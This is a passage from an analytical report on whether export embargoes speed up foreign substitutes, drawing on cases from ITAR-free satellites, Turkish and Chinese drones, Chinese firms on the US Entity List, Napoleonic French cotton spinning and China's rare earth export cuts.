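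The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites it called "ITAR-free". A Chinese rocket launched the first, Apstar 6, in April 2005, six years after the rules changed. By 2012, six more had followed, including one for an Indonesian operator and one for the European operator Eutelsat. Alcatel already competed with American manufacturers and only had to replace some parts, so these satellites were not inferior substitutes.

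Thales Alenia did not replace all the American parts in this line of satellites. In 2013 the American electronics company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges over unlicensed exports, including parts for these satellites, and Thales Alenia dropped the line. The United States still had leverage over components several years after it appeared to have lost leverage over complete satellites.

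China was also developing satellites for export. In 2007 it launched one for Nigeria that failed after 18 months, and it later sold others to Venezuela, Pakistan, Bolivia and Laos. China had put a capable communications satellite into orbit in 1997, before the American rules changed, so it would probably have entered the export market anyway. The new rules may have sped this up by making foreign satellites harder for China to buy.

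American manufacturers' share of the world market fell sharply after 1999, and they blamed the rules. The rules probably did some damage, since foreign buyers disliked the delays and the risk that Washington would refuse a licence. But several other things happened at about the same time:

- In the late 1990s American firms had built dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks, which made their starting share unusually high.
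- The collapse of the telecommunications boom then cut orders.
- The euro was weak until about 2002, which made European satellites cheaper.

The market was also small. The world ordered about 20 large commercial satellites a year, so four contracts could move a country's share by 20 percentage points. At that rate, it would have ordered roughly 160 over eight years. The seven satellites sold as ITAR-free and launched by China between 2005 and 2012 were about 4 per cent of that total, so lost sales of this kind cannot explain most of the decline. If the rules did cause most of it, they must have driven away customers who had no plans to use a Chinese rocket, and that effect is much harder to measure.

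In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites off the munitions list but kept the ban on sending them to China. American firms now build most of the world's satellites, largely because SpaceX makes thousands for its own Starlink network. The market share American firms lost after 1999 was therefore a poor guide to the state of the industry two decades later.

Satellite navigation is a better example of a threat creating new producers. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* attributes Europe's Galileo, Russia's revival of GLONASS and China's BeiDou to this possibility. The three projects cost tens of billions of dollars combined, and GPS was free, so none of these governments was trying to save money. They also wanted prestige, work for domestic industry and their own military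 signals, but fear of being cut off is a convincing part of the explanation, even for the United States' European allies.

### Armed drones

The United States limited its exports of armed drones, which gave other sellers an opportunity. It first used an armed Predator in combat in 2001. The strictest rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime covered large drones such as the Reaper, the Predator's successor. Washington sold armed Reapers to Britain and a few other close allies and refused or delayed most other requests.

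China was not a member of the regime and sold more freely. By the mid-2010s the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Nigeria all had armed Chinese drones. After the United States refused Jordan's request for drones in 2014, Jordan bought Chinese ones within about two years. China filled the gap much faster than Jordan could have built its own drone industry, as it also did by supplying reactors to Pakistan.

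These countries bought Chinese drones even though the drones were not as good as American ones. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, and Iraq had trouble keeping its fleet flying.

Turkey took longer to acquire armed drones because it developed its own. Around 2010, opposition in Congress blocked its efforts to buy them from the United States. A Turkish company, Baykar, first fired a missile from its Bayraktar TB2 in December 2015. The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, less than a tenth of a Reaper's load, and has often sold for around $5 million, a fraction of the Reaper's price. Baykar has since sold it to more than 30 countries. Many of these buyers would not have wanted a Reaper or been able to afford one, so American restraint only partly explains the TB2's success.

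Turkey was already a member of the control regime. The TB2's payload is well below the 500-kilogram threshold for the regime's strictest rules, so its sales did not face the presumption of denial that suppliers had agreed to apply to large drones. Turkey, a new producer, found many customers for its smaller drone.

It is hard to say how much American restrictions on drone sales sped up the rise of China and Turkey as exporters. Turkey had started a drone programme in 2004, before Congress blocked its requests for American drones, and China was building armed drones for its own forces. Israel had also exported drones for decades. If the United States had sold drones on easier terms, it would probably have kept some early customers, especially in the Gulf and Jordan, and left Chinese companies with less money and combat experience. But China and Turkey would probably still have become exporters.

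It is easy to credit an embargo with work that began before it. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the cameras used on the TB2, after Azerbaijan used the drone in its war with Armenia. Within weeks Baykar was testing a camera from the Turkish company Aselsan. Aselsan had been working on that camera for years, so the embargo probably sped up the switch to it much more than its development.

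### Speed and lasting leverage

The table compares the cases. Soviet supercomputers have no single date of refusal, so their delay runs from the arrival of the first Cray.

| Case | Time to a first unit | Frontier gap | New producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet supercomputers | About 10 years after the Cray-1 | About 10 years, and wider in volume and quality | None outside the Soviet bloc |
| Indian cryogenic engine | 20 years (1993–2014) | About 50 years after the first American flight, with a fifth of Ariane 5's capacity | India, from 2022 |
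| Indian supercomputer | 4 years (1987–1991) | About one-sixteenth of the leading Cray's peak speed | India, on a very small scale |
| European ITAR-free satellites | 6 years (1999–2005) | Little or none | An existing European rival, and later China |
| Turkish armed drone | About 5 years (2010–2015) | 14 years after the armed Predator, with a much smaller payload | China and Turkey, on a large scale |

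The three quickest substitutes came from builders that could still get most of what they needed from abroad or already had it. India could buy transputers, Alcatel already made satellites, and Baykar built the TB2 with an Austrian engine and a Canadian camera. Substitution took longer for ISRO, which had to master an unfamiliar engine after losing its teacher, and for Soviet designers, who had to develop almost every part of a computer at home. A control on a finished product is therefore likely to fail much sooner than one that also covers the parts, tools and expertise needed to make it.

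How quickly a country built its own version of a technology was a poor guide to how much leverage the original supplier kept. India built a supercomputer in four years and still went back to Cray. Turkey took about as long to arm a drone, and the United States lost much of its influence over who could have armed drones. This was probably because supercomputer users had to keep up with a rising standard, while many armies were content with a cheap drone that could find and hit a target.

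## Studies of Chinese firms cut off from American goods

The histories of embargoed countries don't show what each would have built if its suppliers had kept selling. Studies of Chinese firms can come closer to showing this by comparing firms and products hit by American export controls with similar ones that were spared. Most find that firms filed more patents after losing American goods, but a World Bank study finds that they filed fewer, and the evidence that they spent more on research is weak. The evidence that the controls sped up innovation is most consistent for Chinese firms that could supply replacements.

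### How a comparison group works

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms equipment maker, on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, report that Huawei's research spending rose by 59 per cent between 2018 and 2022, from 101.5 billion yuan to 161.5 billion. It had risen by 70 per cent in the three years before 2018, so annual growth slowed from about 19 per cent before the listing to 12 per cent after it. These figures don't establish whether the listing spurred Huawei's research or held it back. Growth slowed, but Huawei's sales also suffered badly, and a firm in that position might have been expected to cut research.

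To measure an export control's effect, it is better to compare the firms that lost American goods with similar firms that kept their suppliers than with their own past. Suppose the firms that lost American goods filed 10 patent applications a year before the export control and 20 a year after it, while the similar firms went from 10 to 16. The first group's applications rose by 10, but they would probably have risen by 6 anyway, as the second group's did, so the export control added 4. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

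The estimate is valid only if the restricted and unrestricted firms would have grown by the same amount without the control. But the US government targets firms whose technology worries it, and these may already have been growing faster. Researchers try to correct for this by pairing each restricted firm with an unrestricted one that had a similar record, and checking that the two groups grew at similar rates before the control. They cannot match firms on things they don't observe, such as a secret project that brought a firm to Washington's attention.

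The comparison firms may also react to the export control. Suppose a restricted firm raises its research spending from 100 to 130, and an unrestricted rival that fears being restricted too raises its own from 100 to 125, when both would otherwise have reached 110. A study comparing the two would estimate an effect of 5, although the control added 20 at the restricted firm and 15 at its rival.

### The 2007 rule on military uses

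The cleanest comparison comes from a June 2007 rule that required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would use them for military purposes. The draft rule of July 2006 covered 77 categories of product. After public comments, officials reviewed each category's military value, how much the United States exported and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere. They dropped 18 categories, leaving 59.

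Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the 18 dropped ones. They followed about 10,400 firms until 2013. The last row of the table covers a separate sample of Chinese suppliers.

| Outcome | Share of firms before 2007 | Change in that share, in percentage points | Change in the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
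| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| Research and development (R&D) spending | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Applications related to controlled products | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
| Applications on other subjects | 12% | +2.9 | +41.6% |
| Suppliers' applications related to controlled products | 2% | +4.4 | +361% |

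Firms did not replace the lost American goods by buying from other countries. They seem to have responded with more research instead, and private firms accounted for most of the increase.

The fall in imports was probably smaller than 89.5 per cent. The study counted a firm as exposed if it had bought a controlled product at any time in the years before the rule. Some firms buy a specialised machine only once, so this group's purchases would have dropped after 2006 even without the rule. The comparison firms were those that had bought none, so their purchases of controlled products could only rise. The rule did have an effect, since controlled products' share of China's imports from the United States fell after 2007.

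The rise in unrelated patents is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that firms adapted in many ways instead of just copying the missing goods. It could also mean that the exposed firms were in industries where patenting was booming anyway. Electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was one of the two largest groups among controlled products but not among dropped ones. Hayakawa and Yang cite research showing that Chinese telecoms and computer firms outdid other industries in patents between 2007 and 2011 and were more inclined to patent for strategic reasons.

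Liu and colleagues tested for this kind of problem by pairing exposed firms with comparison firms that had similar sales, staff, research and patent records, allowing for differences between industries. The patent results held up, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could explain it. Another test weighted the comparison firms so that their earlier trends matched those of the exposed firms. In that test, the result for R&D spending was significant but the result for total patents was not, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the much smaller sample the test required.

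The rise in patents related to the controlled products is the only innovation result in the study that stayed significant in all of these tests. These patents are also the most relevant to replacing an import, but they were rare. About one firm in fifty filed any before the rule, and the rule added roughly one more firm in a hundred. Exposed firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, so any inventions had not made up for the loss by 2013.

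The study's most striking figure, the 361 per cent rise among suppliers, is also one of its least reliable. It amounts to about one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers, or fewer than a hundred a year across the 1,321 exposed suppliers in the sample. The tax records that show who sold to whom begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues assumed that a firm's suppliers in that year had also supplied it before 2007. A Chinese company that developed a good substitute after 2007 was more likely to have won these firms as customers by 2014. The sample may therefore include too many successful inventors, which would inflate the estimate.

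### Patents and research at firms on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts named organisations instead of products. Before 2018 the United States never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year, but it has since added about 140 a year on average. In practice, a listed firm's suppliers need a licence for everything American export rules cover, and officials usually start from a presumption of refusal.

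Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that adding Chinese firms to the Entity List reduced their patenting. They identified 182 listed firms among about 28,000 Chinese firms that patented regularly, then compared those added between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent records. Listed firms' applications fell by 9.9 per cent relative to the comparison group. The fall was 14 per cent when the study gave more weight to patents with more later citations, so the quality of the firms' patents seems to have fallen too.

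The whole decline came from firms that had previously patented with an American co-inventor. Firms without such partners filed at least as many patents as before. The loss of Russian teachers had a similar effect on India's cryogenic engine programme. The most innovative tenth of firms in each industry lost less than others, as did firms in sectors where China was already close to the American level.

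The difference between firms with and without American partners may have other causes. Firms with American co-inventors may also have relied more on American chips and software, or sold more abroad. Some co-inventors may have worked in the firm's own American laboratory, and closing it would reduce the firm's patents without affecting its engineers in China. The follow-up was also short, since the large waves of listings began only in 2018. Cao and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade as China's own research improves.

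Hayakawa and Yang studied publicly traded Chinese manufacturers and information technology firms from 2015 to 2022. They matched firms listed under American export restrictions with unlisted firms that had similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies. In the year of listing, R&D spending did not change significantly, total assets fell by about 6 per cent, and government subsidies rose by about 23 per cent.

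These results may explain why some earlier studies found that listing made firms more research-intensive. Several studies had divided R&D by total assets. If a firm spends 5 on research and its assets fall from 100 to 94, that ratio rises from 5 to 5.3 per cent, although the firm is doing no more research. This explanation is only partly supported, because the fall in assets disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang used a different statistical method. They found no increase in research with either method.

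They also found that the effects on firms depended on how strictly American officials treated them. Firms whose suppliers could apply for licences case by case built up their inventories, probably in case the rules tightened. Those facing a presumption of denial received more subsidies. Either the inventories or the subsidies could have kept existing research projects going, which may be why the average firm's spending did not change.

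Other studies of publicly traded companies report more patenting. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, find that patent applications and research spending rose between 2017 and 2022, mainly at firms facing strong competition and high costs. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) covers 2,891 manufacturers from 2015 to 2023 and finds that listing raised applications for invention patents, the type that Chinese examiners check most rigorously, by about 28 per cent.

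The same study found that the quality of applications fell, as measured by the share granted within 18 months. It used this measure on the theory that firms with valuable inventions ask for quick examination and that good applications need fewer rounds of review. The share fell by nearly 4 percentage points from an average of about 9 per cent. A firm that had been filing 100 applications a year and winning 9 quick grants would now file 128 and win only about 7. Speed is a crude measure of quality, since the patent office also gives priority to fields that the government favours. But a broader measure, the share of applications eventually granted, also fell, by about 8 percentage points.

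The timing of the extra applications is another reason to doubt that they came from new research. They began to rise in the year of listing, too soon for most research prompted by the listing to have produced an invention. Firms may have been filing applications for work they had already done, or splitting one invention across several applications.

### What listing did to firms' finances

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026) is by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, three economists at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. It found that over the five years after listing, firms' revenue was on average 58 per cent lower than the comparison group's experience would predict, their staff 33 per cent smaller and their total assets 36 per cent lower. Neither their profits nor their solvency ratio, which measures how well a firm can cover its debts, changed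 significantly.

The fall in revenue is surprising, because the Entity List restricts what a firm can buy, not what it can sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the firms' products got worse without American parts, that customers saw them as risky, or that the firms could not make enough to fill their orders. The listed firms don't seem to have gained the captive market that an embargo can create, perhaps because they were the buyers in that market and other Chinese firms were the sellers.

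The sample was small and unusual. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough financial data, and they averaged roughly 640 employees before listing, so the results may not apply to a company as large as Huawei. The study also required at least three years of data after listing, which excluded firms that collapsed quickly and made survival look easier than it was. But a firm that moved its business to a new company outside the list would appear to have shrunk even if its owners had lost little. The data do not show how often this happened.

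### Firms that sell the replacements

Losing an American supplier hurts the Chinese firms that bought its parts but creates potential customers for Chinese firms able to make those parts. Several studies find gains among these domestic suppliers, even when their findings about the buyers differ.

Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), summarising their earlier paper, report that sanctions hurt the targeted Chinese firms and those downstream of them, while upstream firms became more productive and produced more original inventions. Cao and colleagues used a similar method and also found that patenting rose modestly upstream and fell downstream. "Upstream" here refers to patent citations, so if chip patents often cite patents on specialised chemicals, chemicals are upstream of chips. Citations are an imperfect guide to who sells to whom.

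Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found that when the United States put a Chinese firm on an export restriction list, the shares of its Chinese suppliers rose and those of its American suppliers fell. Investors apparently expected the Chinese suppliers to take over some of the American suppliers' business. The Chinese suppliers' profits, research spending and patenting later grew. Liu, Ruan and Zheng call this draft very preliminary, so its estimates may change.

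Despite its problems, the 2007 study's supplier result supports the same conclusion. None of these findings is strong alone, but they come from different data and methods and match what theory predicts for a firm that gains customers without losing its own inputs.

### Why the results clash

The table sets out the main differences. "Listed" means on the Entity List.

| Study | Firms affected | Patents | R&D spending |
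|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of products controlled in 2007 | Up 41% | Up 49%, but not significant in the matched sample |
| Cao and colleagues | Regular patenters listed in 2013–19 | Down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality | Not studied |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded firms listed in 2018–22 | Not studied | No significant change |
| Zhang and colleagues | Publicly traded firms, studied in 2017–22 | Up | Up |
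| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Publicly traded manufacturers listed in 2018–23 | Up 28%, with lower quality | Not a main outcome |

A firm affected by the 2007 rule lost easy access to certain products but could still buy other American goods and work with American engineers. It had a reason to develop a replacement and still had most of what it needed to do so. A firm on the Entity List could lose nearly all its American inputs at once, along with its research partners. It is therefore not surprising that there is better evidence of firms responding usefully to the 2007 rule, the milder control.

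Studies of the Entity List disagree partly because they count patents differently. Cao and colleagues counted each invention once, at its first filing anywhere in the world, and gave more weight to inventions that others cited. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* counted applications in China. A firm that files more minor patents but makes fewer important inventions would look more innovative in a count of applications and less innovative in a count adjusted for quality. But Cao and colleagues also found a decline in the unadjusted count, so quality can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also covered different firms and years, and Cao and colleagues' sample included much less time after the big waves of listings.

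The conflicting findings on research spending are harder to reconcile, because Zhang and colleagues studied the same kind of company as Hayakawa and Yang, over nearly the same years. Matching does not seem to explain the difference, since Hayakawa and Yang found no significant increase even without it. Because the result depends so much on the choice of firms and statistical controls, it is weak evidence that listing made firms do more research.

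Subsidies complicate both measures. If Beijing subsidises a firm because Washington has listed it, the research this funds is a consequence of denial and belongs in any estimate of acceleration. But the subsidy may also fund applications that the firm files mainly to please officials. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* found that quality fell mostly at state-owned firms and in fields that industrial policy did not favour. If the government took the money from unlisted firms, the country as a whole also gained less than the listed firms did.

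The comparison groups have probably also become less reliable. In 2007 few Chinese firms had reason to expect a general cutoff, but after the Huawei listing almost any advanced firm could imagine being next. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge that the trade war may have pushed listed and unlisted firms in the same direction. If so, research could have increased greatly at both, and they would still have found no difference. Studies of individual listings are therefore better at showing the effects on a target than at measuring a whole country's response to the threat.

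The 2007 rule probably led some firms to develop technology related to the controlled products, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Listing seems to have made the targeted firms smaller and, in most studies, led them to file more patents, but there is no good evidence that they invented more.

### Patents are a poor measure of chipmaking

China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) explains that patent statistics can reflect commercial strategy, export plans, government incentives and the rules of the patent system, as well as invention. Government incentives have been especially strong in China. According to CSIS's *Are Patents Indicative of Chinese Innovation?*, the national patent strategy for 2011 to 2020 treated patents as equivalent to innovation and called for rewards for filing them, and many of the resulting patents covered small design changes.

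*The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) also finds that Chinese patenting has become narrower and less innovative over time, so an extra hundred patents in 2022 may represent less progress than an extra hundred in 2007. Liu and colleagues show that granted patents also rose after the 2007 rule, which partly addresses the concern about quality, but a granted patent can still cover a minor improvement.

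Counting only patents filed abroad, where firms face higher costs and different examiners, creates other problems. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) reports that only 1 per cent of Chinese patents are also filed at the US patent office. Controls can also change where firms file. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that Chinese technology companies had less reason to innovate for the American market as it shrank for them, and filed fewer patents overseas. A fall in foreign filings could therefore reflect lost customers as much as a reduced ability to innovate.

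Even an excellent patent may be weak evidence that a factory can make a leading chip. Suppose a chip needs 1,000 manufacturing steps, and one faulty step ruins it. About 37 per cent of the chips come out good if each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, and about 90 per cent do if each works 99.99 per cent of the time. Engineers achieve that improvement by adjusting machines, materials and temperatures over months or years of production. Much of what they learn never appears in a patent, because it is too specific to one factory or the firm prefers to keep it secret.

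Patent counts could understate or overstate progress. China's patent office normally publishes an application within 18 months, so a listed firm that had found a way to do without a restricted American tool might not file for a patent, to keep American officials from learning about it. A firm could also file thousands of patents on chip designs and still have no factory able to make the chips.

A chipmaker also needs all the important steps to work at the same time. If Chinese firms greatly improve ten kinds of equipment but an eleventh still limits production, their patents will rise in ten fields while output of advanced chips barely changes. Progress on the eleventh might add only a handful of patents but allow output to jump. A patent count gives all these inventions equal weight, even though the one that relieves the chokepoint is much more valuable.

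None of the studies measures how long Chinese substitutes took, what they cost or how far they lagged behind the best foreign products. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting improvements in technology or large gains in productivity. The number of usable AI chips that Chinese factories produce measures remaining supplier leverage much more directly than the number of patents their engineers file.

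## Cotton spinning in Napoleonic France and rare earths after 2010

The studies of Chinese firms cover less than a decade, which is too short to show whether an industry that grows under denial survives once the foreign goods come back. Two other episodes have run long enough. French cotton spinning expanded while a wartime blockade kept out British yarn, and the regions with the most protection were still ahead in 1887. After China cut its exports of rare earth metals in 2010, foreign manufacturers found ways to use less of them, yet China could use the same leverage again in 2025. The outcomes probably differed partly because, when cheap supply returned, France went on banning British textiles until 1860, while most buyers of rare earths went back to China.

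### British yarn and French spindles

In the late eighteenth century Britain sold cotton yarn abroad but banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. France partly evaded the ban by sending spies, obtaining blueprints and recruiting British engineers, and the French state paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. Even so, in 1790 France had only about 900 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, while Britain had about 18,000. At the start of the Napoleonic blockade, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

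In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports he controlled to British goods, hoping to damage Britain's economy rather than to help cotton spinners. He disliked cotton because France had to import it, and he offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax. Governments normally protect industries they already expect to succeed, so this case is unusually useful as evidence. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used the blockade to test whether temporary protection can create a lasting industry.

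The test works because the blockade was much tighter in some places than in others. French troops could close the northern coasts, but the British navy controlled the Mediterranean, and Spain opened to British trade after rising against French rule in 1808. Juhász's 2015 draft uses shipping records to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department before and during the wars, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average distance rose from the equivalent of 379 kilometres by land to 1,055. It rose most in the north-west and least in the south-east, so northern spinners gained much more protection from British yarn.

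Between 1803 and 1812 the number of mechanical spindles in the French Empire grew from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Two departments in the far north replaced two around Lyon as the largest in spinning. Capacity fell in every department near the Spanish border, and modern firms there went bankrupt. Juhász compared a department at the 25th percentile of distance increases with one at the 75th. The department at the 75th percentile gained more capacity per person, by roughly the average department's capacity per person in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new technology to adopt, did not follow this pattern, so a general boom in northern industry is a less likely explanation.

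The effect outlasted the blockade. For each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of its protection, it had two or three extra in 1840 and five or six extra in 1887. The total number of spindles in France grew at about the same rate, from 1 million to 3 million to almost 5 million, so the protected departments roughly kept the share they had gained. They also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the century, but not later. Juhász thinks spinners learned by doing and nearby firms learned from each other. The long-run estimates are less certain than the short-run ones because distance was a statistically weak predictor of 1812 capacity in the smaller sample available for later years.

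A comparison between French departments is better at showing where spinning settled than how much France gained. If the blockade caused a mill to open in Lille instead of Lyon, the comparison shows an effect, even though France has no more mills than it would have had otherwise. The national figures suggest that the effect was not only relocation. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and a net exporter by the end of the blockade, and cotton goods made up 7.5 per cent of its exports by 1828.

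### Half of an embargo

The blockade resembled an embargo mainly in removing a foreign competitor. Britain was already refusing to let its machines and skilled workers leave, and it continued to do so, so the blockade changed French access to them much less than access to yarn. Raw cotton became more expensive, but by about the same amount in the north and the south. Juhász's estimates therefore measure the benefit of a captive market and leave out most of the harm an embargo can do. A Chinese firm on the Entity List is in nearly the opposite position, since it loses inputs and may gain no customers.

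Spinning machines were also easy to build by modern standards. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and most French machines in this period probably still ran on muscle power. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász warns against applying the result directly to modern trade policy, because multinational companies can now move technology and staff between countries much more easily. A country might therefore catch up today without protection, unless an embargo forbids those companies to help.

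The French case is more useful for judging a policy of selling a product while withholding the machines that make it. Britain did this with yarn, and French spinners stayed small even though they had the machine designs. They expanded when yarn became expensive, mainly where it became most expensive. This fits the idea that continued sales preserve a supplier's leverage until the buyer's government shuts out the imports, which Napoleon did for other reasons.

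French spinners still did not catch up with Britain. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a critique on an economic history blog, notes that France kept British textiles out until 1860 and then imposed tariffs of 20 to 30 per cent. In the late 1850s, half a century after the blockade began, output per worker in French cotton spinning was about 40 per cent of the British level, roughly where Britain had been in 1830. French yarn and cloth cost about 25 per cent more than British, although French wages were more than a third lower.

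Pseudoerasmus suspects that long protection helped keep the industry backward. Juhász replied that it was hard to see how France would have moved into factory production so early without the blockade. Both could be right. The import ban covered the whole country, so it cannot easily explain why the north stayed ahead of the south, but it may well explain why France still had a large cotton industry. Nobody can say how many of the new mills would have survived if France had again allowed free imports of British yarn in 1815.

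### How manufacturers responded to China's export cuts

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, batteries, catalysts and lasers. Most are fairly common in the ground, but separating them from each other is difficult, and the processing is toxic. In 2009 China produced 98 per cent of the world's mined supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent. That September, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coastguard vessels, China reportedly stopped shipments to Japan. Prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the metal. China removed the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

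Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, asked whether the shortage led the industries that use rare earths to find ways of needing less. They gave each industry an exposure score:

exposure = sum, over the metals, of (amount required × difficulty of replacing the metal)

The amount required includes the metals in the parts an industry buys. The difficulty of replacement runs from 0, for a metal with perfect substitutes, to 100, for one with none, and is based on expert judgements of the technology available in 2008. If two industries need the same value of rare earths per dollar of output, but one uses a metal rated 90 and the other a metal rated 45, the first is twice as exposed.

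They then collected granted patents that mentioned rare earths and used a language model to identify inventions that replaced the metals or used them more efficiently, and to match each one to an industry. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than another had 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010, relative to the earlier pattern. Chinese industries, which still had plentiful rare earths, had no significant increase. The South Korean firm Daesung Electric, for example, patented a position sensor that needed no rare earth magnet and cited the recent price rise as a reason in its application.

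Outside China, the same difference in exposure was also associated with export growth that was 0.35 percentage points a year faster in 2010–18 than in 2002–09, or about 3 per cent over eight years. The estimate was largest for Japan, and for the United States alone it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The patent result is fairly convincing. Alfaro and colleagues allowed for each industry's total patenting, which helps rule out growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines in the same years as the cause of the extra rare earth patents. The surge also faded after 2015, when China lifted its quotas, whereas a green technology boom would have continued. The export result is weaker, since a gain of 3 per cent over eight years could easily have other causes. It is also based on comparing industries within a country, so it does not show that the country's total exports rose.

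Some of the inventions did little to reduce dependence on rare earths. One patent that the language model classed as improving the use of rare earths covers golf-ball rubber made with a neodymium catalyst, and a company that adopts it still has to buy neodymium. The exposure score covers only five metals, and only one of them, dysprosium, was among the seven that China restricted in April 2025.

In *When supply shocks to essential inputs spur innovation*, Alfaro and colleagues compare their finding with a claim by Nvidia executives that American chip controls have spurred Chinese innovation. The comparison fits companies that learn to train AI models with fewer chips better than it fits chip factories, because the study measures how buyers economised on rare earths, not how they learned to produce them.

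### Why the leverage came back

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, exports fell sharply within weeks, and some carmakers cut production or temporarily closed plants. In October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, but it suspended these controls a month later, after a summit with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The April licence requirement is still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

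The market adjustments that ended the shortage after China's 2010 rare earth embargo did not create a lasting alternative supply, so the episode is a poor guide to how much leverage China would have 15 years later, though many people found it reassuring. The adjustments did limit the damage at the time. HumanProgress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* describes how small miners evaded the Chinese controls, refineries switched catalysts and magnet makers used less rare earth material, until prices fell back to where they had been. In *Market structure and economic sanctions* (2021), Gholz and Hughes similarly find that market adjustments kept down the cost of the embargo to Japan.

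The IEA credits Japanese policy after 2010 with cutting the country's total demand for rare earths by 30 per cent. But world demand for the four main magnet metals has doubled since 2015, mostly because of electric cars, wind turbines and other new uses. This growth outweighed the savings made in each product. A carmaker that halves the dysprosium in each motor but makes three times as many motors needs 50 per cent more dysprosium.

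New mines and refineries came too late to benefit from the high prices. The American company Molycorp had bought Mountain Pass in California, once the world's main source of rare earths, and spent years getting it back into production. By the end of 2015 Molycorp was bankrupt and the mine had closed. MP Materials restarted it in 2018 with a Chinese mining company as a minority shareholder, and for years sent its ore concentrate to China for refining. The Australian company Lynas opened a refinery in Malaysia in 2013 and survived the fall in prices, helped by Japanese loans. But that refinery produced mainly the lighter rare earths, and the 2025 licences applied mostly to the heavier ones, where China had hardly any competition.

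Alfaro and colleagues attribute the fall in prices mainly to the loosening of China's export restrictions, and also to lower demand and, to a lesser extent, new foreign production. The buyers' two responses, using less and developing new sources, therefore worked against each other, because lower demand made it harder for new mines to cover their costs. The legal victory at the World Trade Organization also hurt China's competitors, because manufacturers could buy cheap Chinese metal again.

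A hypothetical example shows how falling prices can ruin a new producer. The IEA estimates that refineries for critical minerals cost about 50 per cent more to run outside the dominant supplier. If a Chinese refinery spends $100 on each kilogram, a foreign one would therefore spend about $150. If an export cut then pushes the price to $400, investors start to build. But if the foreign refinery opens five years later, when the price has fallen to $120, it loses $30 on every kilogram before repaying any construction costs. Ordinary sales at the Chinese cost of production would have this result even if China did not intend it, though some critics accuse its state-owned producers of flooding the market on purpose.

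China lost market share mostly in mining, which was the easiest stage to replace. Andaman Partners' *Rare Earths Remain a China-Controlled Supply Chain Despite Diversification Efforts* (2026) puts China's share of all mined rare earths at about 69 per cent in 2025. The IEA puts its share of mined magnet metals alone at 60 per cent in 2024. China remained dominant at the later stages, although the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* reports that its share of refining has recently fallen.

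| Stage | China's earlier share | China's recent share |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 98% (2009) | About 69% (2025) |
| Refining | Over 90% (2023) | 85% (2025) |
| Permanent magnets | About 50% (2005) | 94% (2024) |

A country with its own rare earth mine still depends on China if it lacks a refinery or a magnet factory. China's share of magnet production almost doubled between 2005 and 2024, although some of that increase came before the 2010 export cuts. China now also has leverage over magnet-making equipment. Only one company outside China supplies the machines for a key step in making high-performance magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

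### What renewed supply can undo

Renewed sales restored China's leverage by removing the reason to pay for alternatives. Engineers still knew how to use less of the rare earths, and the patents remained, but mines and refineries needed customers every year. South Africa's enrichment plant closed for much the same reason once the country could buy cheap foreign fuel again.

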